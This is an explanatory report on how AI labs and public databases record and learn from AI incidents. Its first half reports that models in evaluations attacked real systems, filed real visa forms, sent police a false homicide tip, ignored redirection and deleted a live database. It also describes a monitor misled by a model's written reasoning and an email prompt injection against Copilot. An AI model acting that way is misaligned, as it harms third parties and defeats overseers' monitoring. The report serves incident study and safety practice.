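This lesson passed between two rival AI companies in two days, whereas the pizza stores with different owners learned nothing measurable from each other. OpenAI had published the lesson, which the pizza franchisees had no reason to do. The companies also did very similar work, and Anthropic used CyberGym, the test during which the Hugging Face breach happened. Anthropic had also kept its old transcripts, so it could act on the warning immediately.

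Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that AI developers quickly found similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other firms. The think tank CNAS (2026) had warned on July 27 that labs might lack the monitoring to know how often their models misbehaved. By then, Anthropic had found its three incidents but had not announced them.

### How a transcript search works

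Anthropic's first search relied on AI agents to look through the transcripts, and it missed some. In August, staff found a missed set while gathering material for an outside review by METR. These transcripts came from tests that had also had internet access, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two stages. The first looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. In the second, Claude reviewed those transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

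People couldn't have done the second stage themselves. At five minutes per transcript, reading 9.2 million would take one person about 380 working years.

Each stage can miss incidents. If both stages catch 90% of what they should, the whole search catches 81%. Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check, because a search that catches 80% of incidents would find all four about 41% of the time, and one that catches half would find them all about 6% of the time. The four were also alike, since all happened in evaluations from the same partner. An incident that left different traces might be harder to find.

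A model's written reasoning can also mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the incident involving Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, which had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning, and about half when Anthropic removed it. In another of the incidents, the monitor probably would have raised no alarm if the model hadn't written that it had caused harm. A careful search should therefore examine transcripts both with and without the model's reasoning. Anthropic didn't report doing this for all 9.2 million transcripts.

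The search also depends on what people count as serious. Anthropic found no other cases of "similar or worse severity", but there may have been many less severe ones. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes Axios reporting in late September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. A company with that many has to decide which to investigate properly, as a hospital department does when it picks cases for a conference.

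Even so, a company can search its transcripts again when it thinks of a new question. If the engineer's company kept the transcript of her test run, it could find the near miss by searching for commands aimed at live databases, years after she and her two colleagues had left.

### Changing the explanation

Anthropic also used the transcripts to correct its own account. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models. It argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably," that they were in a simulation. It also noted that the newest of the three models had stopped after realizing its target was real, but cautioned against concluding too much from three cases.

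By September, Anthropic thought this account was too generous. Its researchers had restarted the models from points in the old transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did little to change Mythos 5's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model, which had stopped by itself in the original incident, carried on in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

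Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. A company that had preserved only the July lesson would have sealed its test environments and paid less attention to the models. That would have been partly right, since Anthropic still thinks proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

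AI companies can rerun a transcript to check their explanation of an incident. Few other industries can repeat an incident this way, and NASA can't even contact a pilot after removing the pilot's name from a report. But a rerun requires the model as well as the transcript, so a company that deletes an old model loses this option. Anthropic investigated the fourth incident in less depth, partly because it had found the incident so recently and partly because the incident involved an early version of an older model.

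In the September report, Anthropic is also unusually open about one of its own decisions. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early forms of exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Weak evidence suggested that these exercises made models lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose it. Later experiments suggested that the exercises weren't particularly to blame for the laziness and that removing them had probably made the model's behavior worse.

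A future Anthropic employee who wants to drop the exercises because a model seems lazy can find out what happened last time. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about its June 27 decision to let the evaluation continue.

### Visa applications and a police tip

In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases. They were less serious, but they show how an event that nobody notices can happen again.

*Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tests led to one real visa application on a US State Department website in May and 19 more in August. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) says AI agents submitted these incomplete applications after practice environments failed to load. The government hadn't processed any of them when they came to light.

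On July 18, another Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved homicide. The notification went to spam. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later.

Anthropic had told the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, and had prohibited several actions, including purchases and destructive submissions. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's admission that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

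Anthropic doesn't appear to have noticed the May visa application until after the August ones, so it had probably never learned the lesson, rather than forgetting it within three months. Equipment, training and reminders can't help an organization remember a lesson until somebody detects the first event.

A single event is also easy to miss. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, acknowledges that the company had generally run automated reviews of only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Suppose a company reviews a random 5% of its transcripts and recognizes every problem in them. It has a 5% chance of catching a problem that occurs in one run, and a 62% chance of catching it at least once if it occurs in 19 separate runs. Sampling can work well for measuring how often a common problem occurs, but it will usually miss the first case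 of a rare one.

Anthropic had also applied OpenAI's lesson too narrowly at first. It stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, but its agents could still submit real forms in other work. A search for agents that shouldn't have had internet access wouldn't necessarily catch these cases, because using live websites was part of the task in the test that led to the police tip.

A late discovery should also make a company less confident about its other records. In a separate case, Anthropic found that 133 million chats with contractors had run without its filters against bioweapons. It concluded that this implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us," according to The Next Web. Anthropic retroactively raised the risk estimate in its February risk report from very low to low. Companies rarely revise old safety assessments this way, but anyone who relies on the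 original needs to know that it understated the risk.

### What Anthropic changed

By the end of August, Anthropic had built a monitor that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. This built-in safeguard blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also asked outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default, check the connection before every evaluation, and monitor runs as they happen. They should also confirm that each task is solvable, because an agent that can't finish a task often looks for another way to do it.

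One of the rules is simple enough for any lab to copy. Instructions should tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access." If someone has misconfigured the environment, the second sentence is false and could mislead the model, while the first still applies.

Anthropic added pre-release tests for the behavior in the incidents. One is a misconfigured exercise that a model can't solve within the rules. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most, so its high rate is some evidence that the test measures the right thing. The 30% rate is still worrying, though Anthropic points out that the newer models acted this way only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated.

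The new blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior in the old incidents. But as with OpenAI's monitors, a different failure would be a harder test.

After the 20 visa applications and the police tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. This is a stronger measure than rewriting the instructions, which would have dealt with forms but not with other actions people forgot to prohibit. It also makes some tests less realistic, so staff will have a reason to ask for access to be restored, and whoever decides will need to know about the visa applications.

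### METR's review and the criticism

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than OpenAI's, which allowed six days and left out the events of May. Anthropic agreed to eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and to share transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also gave its employees permission to discuss confidential information with METR, which spares them some of the uncertainty that OpenAI's staff may feel after the October dismissals.

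If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9, they ended in early November. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December.

Most importantly, METR could establish whether anyone saw a warning before July 23. In a follow-up letter, U.S. Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic hadn't answered this question when he first asked it on August 10. The office asked whether staff at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed odd activity, whether they had kept records of network traffic, and whose job it was to read them.

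Anthropic wrote in July that neither company knew about the open connection until the review, but an individual employee may still have noticed something earlier. At OpenAI, a team had seen signs of a problem in May that the company's leaders still didn't understand in early July. Transcripts can show what a model did, but not whether an employee saw something strange and decided to ignore it.

Philadelphia police called the delay over the false tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another 11 to disclose it publicly, so earlier detection would have helped much more than faster disclosure. In July, Anthropic notified the affected organizations within four days of starting its search and published within a week, which is quick for this field.

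Anthropic acknowledged that working quickly led to mistakes. Its first search missed a set of transcripts, and its first explanation was wrong in important ways. Publishing early and correcting later is still probably the better policy, because other labs can start checking their own records sooner. But someone has to make sure that people who read the July report also see the September one.

### A warning that might have come too late

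While Anthropic was reviewing its transcripts, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running its own cybersecurity evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and found that agents had taken unapproved action against real people and organizations.

AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, reports 19 such instances in 122 attempts at two challenges between July 25 and 28. None of the agents' attempts succeeded, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that 17 of the instances involved Mythos 5.

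AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so it wouldn't have found the problem by asking Anthropic's question. But Anthropic had identified its own incident with Mythos 5 on July 24, the day before the activity at AISI began. Its July report mentions notifying Irregular and those affected by the incidents before publication, but no other testers. If Anthropic had immediately warned everyone testing the model, AISI might have watched its runs more closely. Anthropic had known for only a day, though, and was still working out what had happened.

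AISI detected its incident within about three days, while Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for seven months. AISI was faster because people were watching data leave the network, which is why Casar's question about network records matters. AISI could have detected the incident even sooner, but it had no purpose-built monitoring of the evaluation in real time. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI planned to introduce active monitoring.

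Failures and lessons can also pass between labs that share a supplier. OpenAI also disclosed an incident in an evaluation by Irregular. According to the security company Hexnode, a fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and one of OpenAI's models attacked the real website. One of Anthropic's incidents involved the same kind of mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm normally checks its invented company names against real ones, but had missed a little-known domain.

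The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the wider pattern as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor" and treats it as a problem in the supply of evaluations. That describes the open connection well, but Anthropic's later experiments show that the models' behavior also mattered. A supplier can see patterns across its customers that no single lab can see, as the Baltimore doctors did when they pooled deaths from different hospitals. If Irregular fixes its name check, every lab that uses its tests benefits, even those that never read an incident report.

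### A manager on medical leave

In October, agents in a test by the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events and reports that the agents didn't get any private data. Trajectory and Epoch published separate accounts on the same day in November.

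Neely (2026) writes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Trajectory then directed them to a local copy of the site, but they went back to the real one twice. It also acknowledged that there was a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

That gap is a small version of the problem that turnover causes. If supervision depends on one person, it can lapse when that person is ill for a few weeks, just as it can when they resign. In Wayne Jowett's case, one colleague's absence left a new registrar without guidance. A company can easily check for this weakness by having a manager hand over a test for a week, stay out of contact, and see whether anyone else knows when to stop it.

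Trajectory's fix also failed twice after the first problem, even though everyone involved was still working with the same case. In response, Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent before testing on someone's site, monitor the test while it runs, and report fully afterwards.

Neely thinks both organizations were more open because each was certain the other would publish. That is plausible here, because Epoch knew what had happened to its website. The same pressure wouldn't have worked in Anthropic's July incidents, where the organizations involved hadn't noticed anything, or with the police department that had a false tip in its spam folder.

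### How the reports compare

| Report | Main causes named | Evidence released | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July and September | Open connection, no stated limits on targets, too little monitoring; later, biased reasoning and recklessness | Detailed accounts, experimental results and one transcript | METR review, new tests and regular reports |
| AISI, August | Five possible factors, including disabled safeguards and no explicit limits on internet use | 35-page technical report | Active monitoring and a study of the models' behavior |
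| Anthropic, October | Instructions that didn't prohibit submitting forms, in the police case | Brief accounts that don't name the organizations | Live internet off until monitoring proves reliable |
| Epoch AI and Trajectory, November | Impossible task, orders never to give up, and a gap in oversight | Separate accounts from both sides | Three proposed standards for evaluators |

The full transcript is the most useful evidence for other labs, because they can use it to test whether their own monitors would catch the same behavior. In July, Anthropic promised to release it within a week. The September report announces the release, so unless an earlier version came out in August, the transcript was almost five weeks late.

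Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), gives less detail, partly because the affected organizations asked Anthropic to limit it. This protects them from copycats, but it also gives other labs less to compare with their own records.

AISI has already delivered part of its follow-up. On October 23, it published a study of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did (AISI, 2026), and by then it had also described improvements to its test security and monitoring. In some of AISI's runs, agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task without doing so. Confirming that every task is solvable, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do, wouldn't have prevented those cases.

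## Public AI incident databases

Anthropic found incidents in its own records after OpenAI published a detailed account, but most AI failures never lead to such a report. Several organizations keep public, searchable databases of AI incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that he began work on one of them, the AI Incident Database, in 2018 because companies were repeating the same mistakes and "there was no collective memory of those failings."

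Journalists, researchers and governments now use these databases to study AI failures. The databases are much less useful to an engineer who wants to know why a system failed and how to prevent a repeat, because the people who write the entries usually don't have that information.

### Five databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit that McGregor directs, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and the editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one they already have. They accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The database records public allegations, and its editors don't rule on whether every claim is true (Atherton and McGregor, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, 2026). It had just over 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and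 colleagues described it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), and 1,597 when Chincholikar and Chawla downloaded it in late July 2026 (*The AI incident disclosure shadow*, 2026).

An entry has a title, a short description, the names of the organizations involved and reports of the incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an early entry about a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in a New Jersey warehouse and put 24 Amazon workers in the hospital. An attached report adds that 54 workers needed treatment and quotes a spokesperson who said that Amazon learns from serious incidents. The entry's description doesn't explain why the robot hit the can or what Amazon changed.

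Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have classified the harm in some incidents. According to the AI Incident Database, two analysts classify each of these incidents separately, colleagues review the results, and someone checks a random selection again before publication. Only 40 of the 307 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla studied had a CSET severity rating.

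The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, relies far more on automation for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news service supplies articles grouped by event, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines a hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident."

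The editors of AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) choose entries by hand. They accept controversies as well as incidents, so an entry doesn't need a single harmful event. A record includes the system's purpose, the ethical issues, the consequences and any responses (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026, *When AI Fails, What's Next?*).

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. Researchers assign each a severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and one of ten types of harm. The tracker therefore lacks any incident that the database's editors missed.

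The newest of the five databases covers only AI agents, which act through tools such as web browsers and code. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes how five researchers at the software company Anaconda built it by searching 17 kinds of sources, including security advisories, court records and other incident databases. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record needs a working source and an exact supporting quotation. The researchers set aside another 52 leads because they couldn't find such support. Anaconda sells security products for agents, which the researchers acknowledge is a conflict of interest.

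| Database | Main sources | Size in 2026 | What a record adds to the basic facts | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submitted news articles, court filings and posts | 1,597 incidents in July | Full set of linked reports | Human editors |
| OECD Monitor | Automatic news feed | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by mid-year | Severity, industry, location, people affected | Language models |
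| AIAAIC | Public sources, mostly news | 1,478 entries in Popchanovska's dataset | Ethical issues and responses | Human editors |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | A relabeled version of that collection | Type of harm, cause and severity score | The original editors choose the cases, and MIT adds the labels |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of public sources | 487 records in September | How the agent acted, what triggered it, any safeguards | One curator and a second reviewer |

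A second reviewer at the Agent Incident Registry checked all 487 records but could see the first reviewer's labels. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but it can't show whether two reviewers working independently would have chosen the same labels.

### A deleted database in two formats

In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Users had repeatedly told it not to make changes. The engineer whose model tried to delete a customer database came close to the same failure, so her company could benefit from a good record of the Replit incident.

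The Agent Incident Registry classifies the deletion as real harm by a semi-autonomous agent. The agent ran several important commands without asking for approval each time, but it was working on a task a user had given it. This classification makes the record easy to find in a search for agents that caused damage without an attacker's help. However, none of the registry's 487 records has information on tool access. The engineer's company would want to know about tool access first, because its weakness was a password that gave access to a live system.

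The AI Incident Database's format preserves more of an incident's history than the registry's does, but less technical detail. Editors can attach many reports to one entry, including articles published months later, so a reader can follow how a company's explanation changed. The registry keeps only short quotations and links that could stop working. However, the AI Incident Database's fields for an agent's autonomy and for technical causes are optional, so a reader might have to go through dozens of articles to learn how much freedom the agent had.

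### How events drop out before anyone records them

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters between an event and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The engineer's near miss would have been lost at the third filter because she only talked about it over lunch and made no record. If half the events that reached each filter passed it, fewer than 2% of all events would reach the database.

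Some kinds of event are much more likely than others to enter public databases. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include an American chatbot's shocking answer that spreads on social media. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The model might do more harm, but no single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone naming the problem.

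Developers could correct some of this bias by reporting their own failures. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethical incidents and found that developers and users reported too little. The Agent Incident Registry draws on more technical sources than the others, but its contents depend heavily on who chooses to publish. One independent security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records that Kumar and colleagues analyzed most closely. Without that site, the share of records with real harm would rise from 24% to 31%. The researchers stress that neither figure estimates how often agents cause harm.

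These collections do include near misses. In an older set of 100 classified incidents in the AI Incident Database, 15 were near misses, 41 had caused harm and the rest were unclear. The share of near misses is much larger than in the French hospital conferences. But journalists can only write about near misses that are visible to outsiders, and most near misses inside AI companies are not.

The entries also cover a wide range of subjects. In September 2026, the newest ones in the AI Incident Database covered police officers using license-plate readers to track women and a medical transcription tool that falsely recorded that a patient used drugs. These incidents matter to the public, but an evaluation designer at an AI lab would have to read many such entries to find one about a badly sealed test environment.

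### Why the counts disagree

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) noted that AI incidents had no agreed definition as of July 2025. Its own definition includes near misses. If the engineer's failed delete command had become public, the AI Incident Database could have listed it as an incident, because its definition covers near harm. The OECD would probably have called it a hazard, and the Agent Incident Registry could have filed it as a safety failure without real harm.

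Databases can also differ on who was responsible. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems. The AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers of the system. The researchers used language models to reassign the roles according to the definitions in European law. They merged records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD Monitor into a set of 9,001 separate incidents since 2016.

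Mengesha and colleagues compared two databases by searching each for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 concerned individual people, three reported safety tests, and three combined many cases into one story. The OECD Monitor returned eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles from these 85 entries, four separate cases remained.

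Some of the duplication arises because the OECD Monitor groups news articles within a rolling four-day window. An article published weeks after the others can therefore become a new incident, as may happen when a lawsuit over a death is filed months later. Human editors handle late articles better, but they have far fewer entries to review.

Even a perfect count of incidents wouldn't show whether chatbots were becoming more dangerous, because it leaves out how many conversations go well. Using figures from OpenAI and estimates of how many people use chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues calculated that harmful conversations of this kind rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, the total number of conversations in which people sought help with such thoughts rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The share that went badly therefore fell from 60% to about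 a third, although more people were affected. These are rough estimates that assume other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, but they show how a growing list of incidents could make a product seem to be getting worse while the average conversation was becoming safer.

### What an investigator would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs to work out why an agent failed. The most important item is the activity log, which should contain the agent's instructions, the material it read, its visible reasoning and its actions. The investigator also needs documents describing the system and recent changes to it, and sometimes access to the same version of the model to run the case again. Finally, the investigator needs to know what the agent's tools let it do, what state they were in, and how the agent got access to them.

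Public databases contain almost none of this. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that outside researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A specially written email could make the assistant leak confidential data, even if the user never clicked on anything in it. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and it is listed in the standard public catalog of software vulnerabilities. The public advisories describe what could happen but not why Copilot followed the email's instructions. It may have failed to tell the hidden instructions apart from the user's, or it may have recognized them and obeyed anyway. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and only the logs could show which is right.

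Without such evidence, classifications by cause stay vague. The AI Incident Database listed "distributional bias" as the cause of one chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities. Ezell and colleagues point out that more information might have revealed a specific mistake, such as bad instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training. A developer can correct such instructions but can't tell from the label "distributional bias" what to change.

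The logs may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database added an entry based on a news story from October 2022. Ordinary logs from a case that old would have been deleted long before the entry was added. Companies that want their incidents to be useful later therefore have to save the evidence when they first notice a problem, whether or not a public database lists it.

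### Records of what companies did next

A record of the fix could help even when nobody knows the cause. Popchanovska and colleagues checked how often the databases contain one. They took the first news article from each of 9,705 entries in the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD Monitor, and used a language model to search for any action that someone took in response. They found at least one such action in about 71% of entries.

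That sounds better than it is, because the researchers counted lawsuits, fines, apologies and denials as responses. They also counted promises without checking whether companies kept them. But because they used only the first article, they will have missed later fixes. The researchers acknowledge that most engineering work after an incident, such as retraining a model or changing how staff monitor it, happens inside companies and never reaches the news.

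Some records describe a useful fix. In one case from the AI Incident Database, Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed internal data, and the company canceled the access token, a kind of digital key, and investigated the impact. Other companies could learn from this to look for forgotten keys. The Agent Incident Registry has a field for safeguards, but for 390 of its 487 records, the sources contain no information on how the safeguards performed, so readers can't use most of the records to find defenses that worked.

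Companies face legal liability for misleading investors in their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so those filings might contain the missing details. Chincholikar and Chawla tested this with incidents dated between 2019 and 2026. They matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies and searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the following 12 months.

Only four of the 307 incidents were identifiable in the filings. For three more, the company mentioned a lawsuit or another legal consequence without clearly describing the event. For 278, the filings discussed a similar technology or type of harm only in general terms, and for the remaining 22 the researchers found nothing related. Companies mostly disclosed incidents that cost a lot of money or led to formal legal action. Examples include losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow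 and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business.

The search seems to have been sound. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents without using search terms and found nothing the search had missed. But Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three-quarters of the incidents in the sample, which left out private companies. A company might also have explained an incident on its own website, which the study didn't search.

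The study shows that someone trying to learn from an incident can't expect a securities filing to include details missing from the news coverage. This doesn't mean the companies broke the law. They have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's bad answer usually doesn't qualify for a company the size of Alphabet.

Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies had described in their filings before and after each incident. In half the cases, the company didn't mention that type of risk in either period. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and they revised their risk descriptions to mention the incident in only about 1% of cases. The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as damage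 to the news media.

### Do developers use the databases?

There is little evidence that developers learn from public AI incident databases. The AI Incident Database lists system architects and product developers among its current users, and McGregor writes that its work has helped thousands of researchers, educators and engineers. Neither gives figures on how often developers consult it or change a product as a result. NASA, by contrast, surveyed its managers and found that few had used its lessons archive.

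Mengesha and colleagues, who come closest to a survey, interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and sent a questionnaire to 44, many of whom they had also interviewed. Of those who answered the questionnaire, 95% said they would use other people's analyses of incident trends if the methods were sound. This measures intentions rather than actual use. Only one respondent came from the technology sector, and most worked in finance, consulting, research or policy. They may be the databases' natural audience, but they don't decide how an AI lab tests its models.

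The Agent Incident Registry is the best example of practical use. Its developers use its records as starting points for new test scenarios. They also compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents, and found that every InjecAgent test involved an attacker who had planted instructions for the agent. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. A company that relied on InjecAgent alone wouldn't be testing for failures like the Replit deletion.

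A tester doesn't need to fully understand the cause of an incident to build a test from it. Knowing that agents sometimes delete things nobody asked them to delete is enough to test whether another agent does the same. But Kumar and colleagues were studying their own registry and don't report that any AI developer has changed its tests because of it.

### Compared with a hospital case conference

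A public database and a case conference both collect failures so that people can avoid repeating them. They have almost opposite strengths.

| | Hospital case conference | Public AI incident database |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects cases | Doctors in the department, sometimes through a review board | Editors or software, from whatever is already public |
| Do insiders speak? | Yes, often the doctor closest to the case | Rarely, and mostly through statements to the press |
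| Are the causes known? | Often, since participants have the patient's chart and can question staff | Seldom beyond what journalists could find out |
| Legal protection | Peer-review privilege in nearly every American state | No special protection for a company that contributes |
| Who must attend or read | American residency programs have to hold the meetings, and mostly doctors attend | Nobody |
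| Follow-up of corrective actions | Uneven: the French hospitals completed 66% of agreed improvements | None, though editors may attach later news |
| Survival of the record | Often poor, and privilege restricts who can read it | Good, because anyone can read it and researchers keep copies |

The difference in readership probably matters most. A medical resident hears about a drug error because her department puts it on the agenda of a meeting she is expected to attend. An engineer at an AI company has to think of searching a public database, usually before she has any reason to believe she's about to make a mistake, and better entries wouldn't change that.

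At a monthly meeting, a company's staff could pick an incident from a public database and discuss whether it could happen to them. For the Replit deletion, they would check which of their agents can reach live data and who has to approve a delete command. The staff would know these answers even though the public record doesn't contain them. Anthropic did a much larger version of this exercise when it searched its transcripts after OpenAI's announcement.

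This would take about an hour a month, plus the time to choose a relevant case. Relevant cases are harder to find among thousands of entries, most of them about other kinds of product. A lab could start with the Agent Incident Registry, which is small and lets readers search by what the agent did. The lab would also need to record the meeting's decisions.

### The maintainers' answer

McGregor advises companies to collect their own incidents, since their engineers understand the systems and have the evidence. He doesn't expect a public database to replace that internal learning. He measures the AI Incident Database's success mostly by how outsiders have used it. For example, the Guardian used its analysis for a report on deepfake fraud, and the OECD drew on its work for a common reporting framework.

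That is a reasonable defense. People don't usually fault a public record of car crashes for lacking the manufacturer's engineering files. Outsiders also need to be able to learn about failures that companies would rather forget, and a database that depended on companies' goodwill might omit them.

McGregor originally wanted companies and governments to run their own collections of incidents and share what they found, but he writes that this network hasn't formed in the way he hoped. The AI Incident Database still invites product developers to search it to avoid others' mistakes, so it's fair to judge it by whether it helps them do that, as well as by its value to outsiders.

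The defense also needs qualifying for trends. McGregor worked with Mengesha and others on the self-harm estimates, which relied mainly on figures from OpenAI. The incident databases could supply only a minimum number of cases and some detail about them. Outsiders therefore still depend on companies to release information that shows whether a danger is growing.

McGregor blames fear of lawsuits for companies' silence. If a company writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone, the victim's lawyers may be able to obtain it. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar suits were pending. He expects such cases to make companies even more reluctant to document harm. He notes that many companies already collect complaints and bug reports, which can serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without being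 labeled that way.

He proposes that a company's lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements, worded so that they don't add to the company's legal risk. The engineer's near miss might become a rule that "test systems must use separate passwords." The rule would protect her successor for as long as people followed it, but it would leave out the history that gives them a reason to keep it. A company could preserve that history in a restricted account of the incident and note beside the rule whom to ask for it.

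### Two editors and a growing pile of reports

The databases' own records also need to be preserved. The Digital Safety Research Institute, a research group that McGregor has also helped lead, provides substantial support to the AI Incident Database, including software engineers. The Collaborative also takes grants and donations. If that support ended, the existing entries could survive, because anyone can download the whole database. Chincholikar and Chawla keep an archived copy of the version they used. The OECD Monitor is harder to copy. Mengesha and colleagues could download only 100 results at a time.

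New entries depend on very few people. The AI Incident Database lists two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton. It credits Atherton with 3,336 report submissions, about 57% of the 5,866 that Mengesha and colleagues counted. He has also contributed 902 new incidents, almost six times as many as all the anonymous contributors together. If he left, the database would lose much of its supply of new cases and years of experience in deciding what counts as an incident.

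The editorial guide that he and McGregor updated in October 2026 is a sensible precaution. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as a growing set of rules, and a new editor couldn't guess them from the one-line definition of an incident. The guide gives definitions and examples for borderline cases, so a successor wouldn't have to work these out again.

Software could also do some of the editors' work. For each new report, an editor has to decide whether the database already covers the event. Russo and colleagues trained software to compare a report's text with existing incidents and suggest the closest matches. The correct incident was among its top three suggestions 98% of the time when it had both the title and the description, and 77% of the time when it had only the title. When the researchers trained it on gradually larger sets of reports, starting with the oldest, the top-three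 rate ranged from 88% to 95%.

These results suggest the software could save editors time, although Russo and colleagues haven't tried it in the database's daily work. Every report in their test belonged to an incident already in the database. In practice, the software would also need to recognize reports of new incidents, or an editor in a hurry might attach them to the wrong incident.

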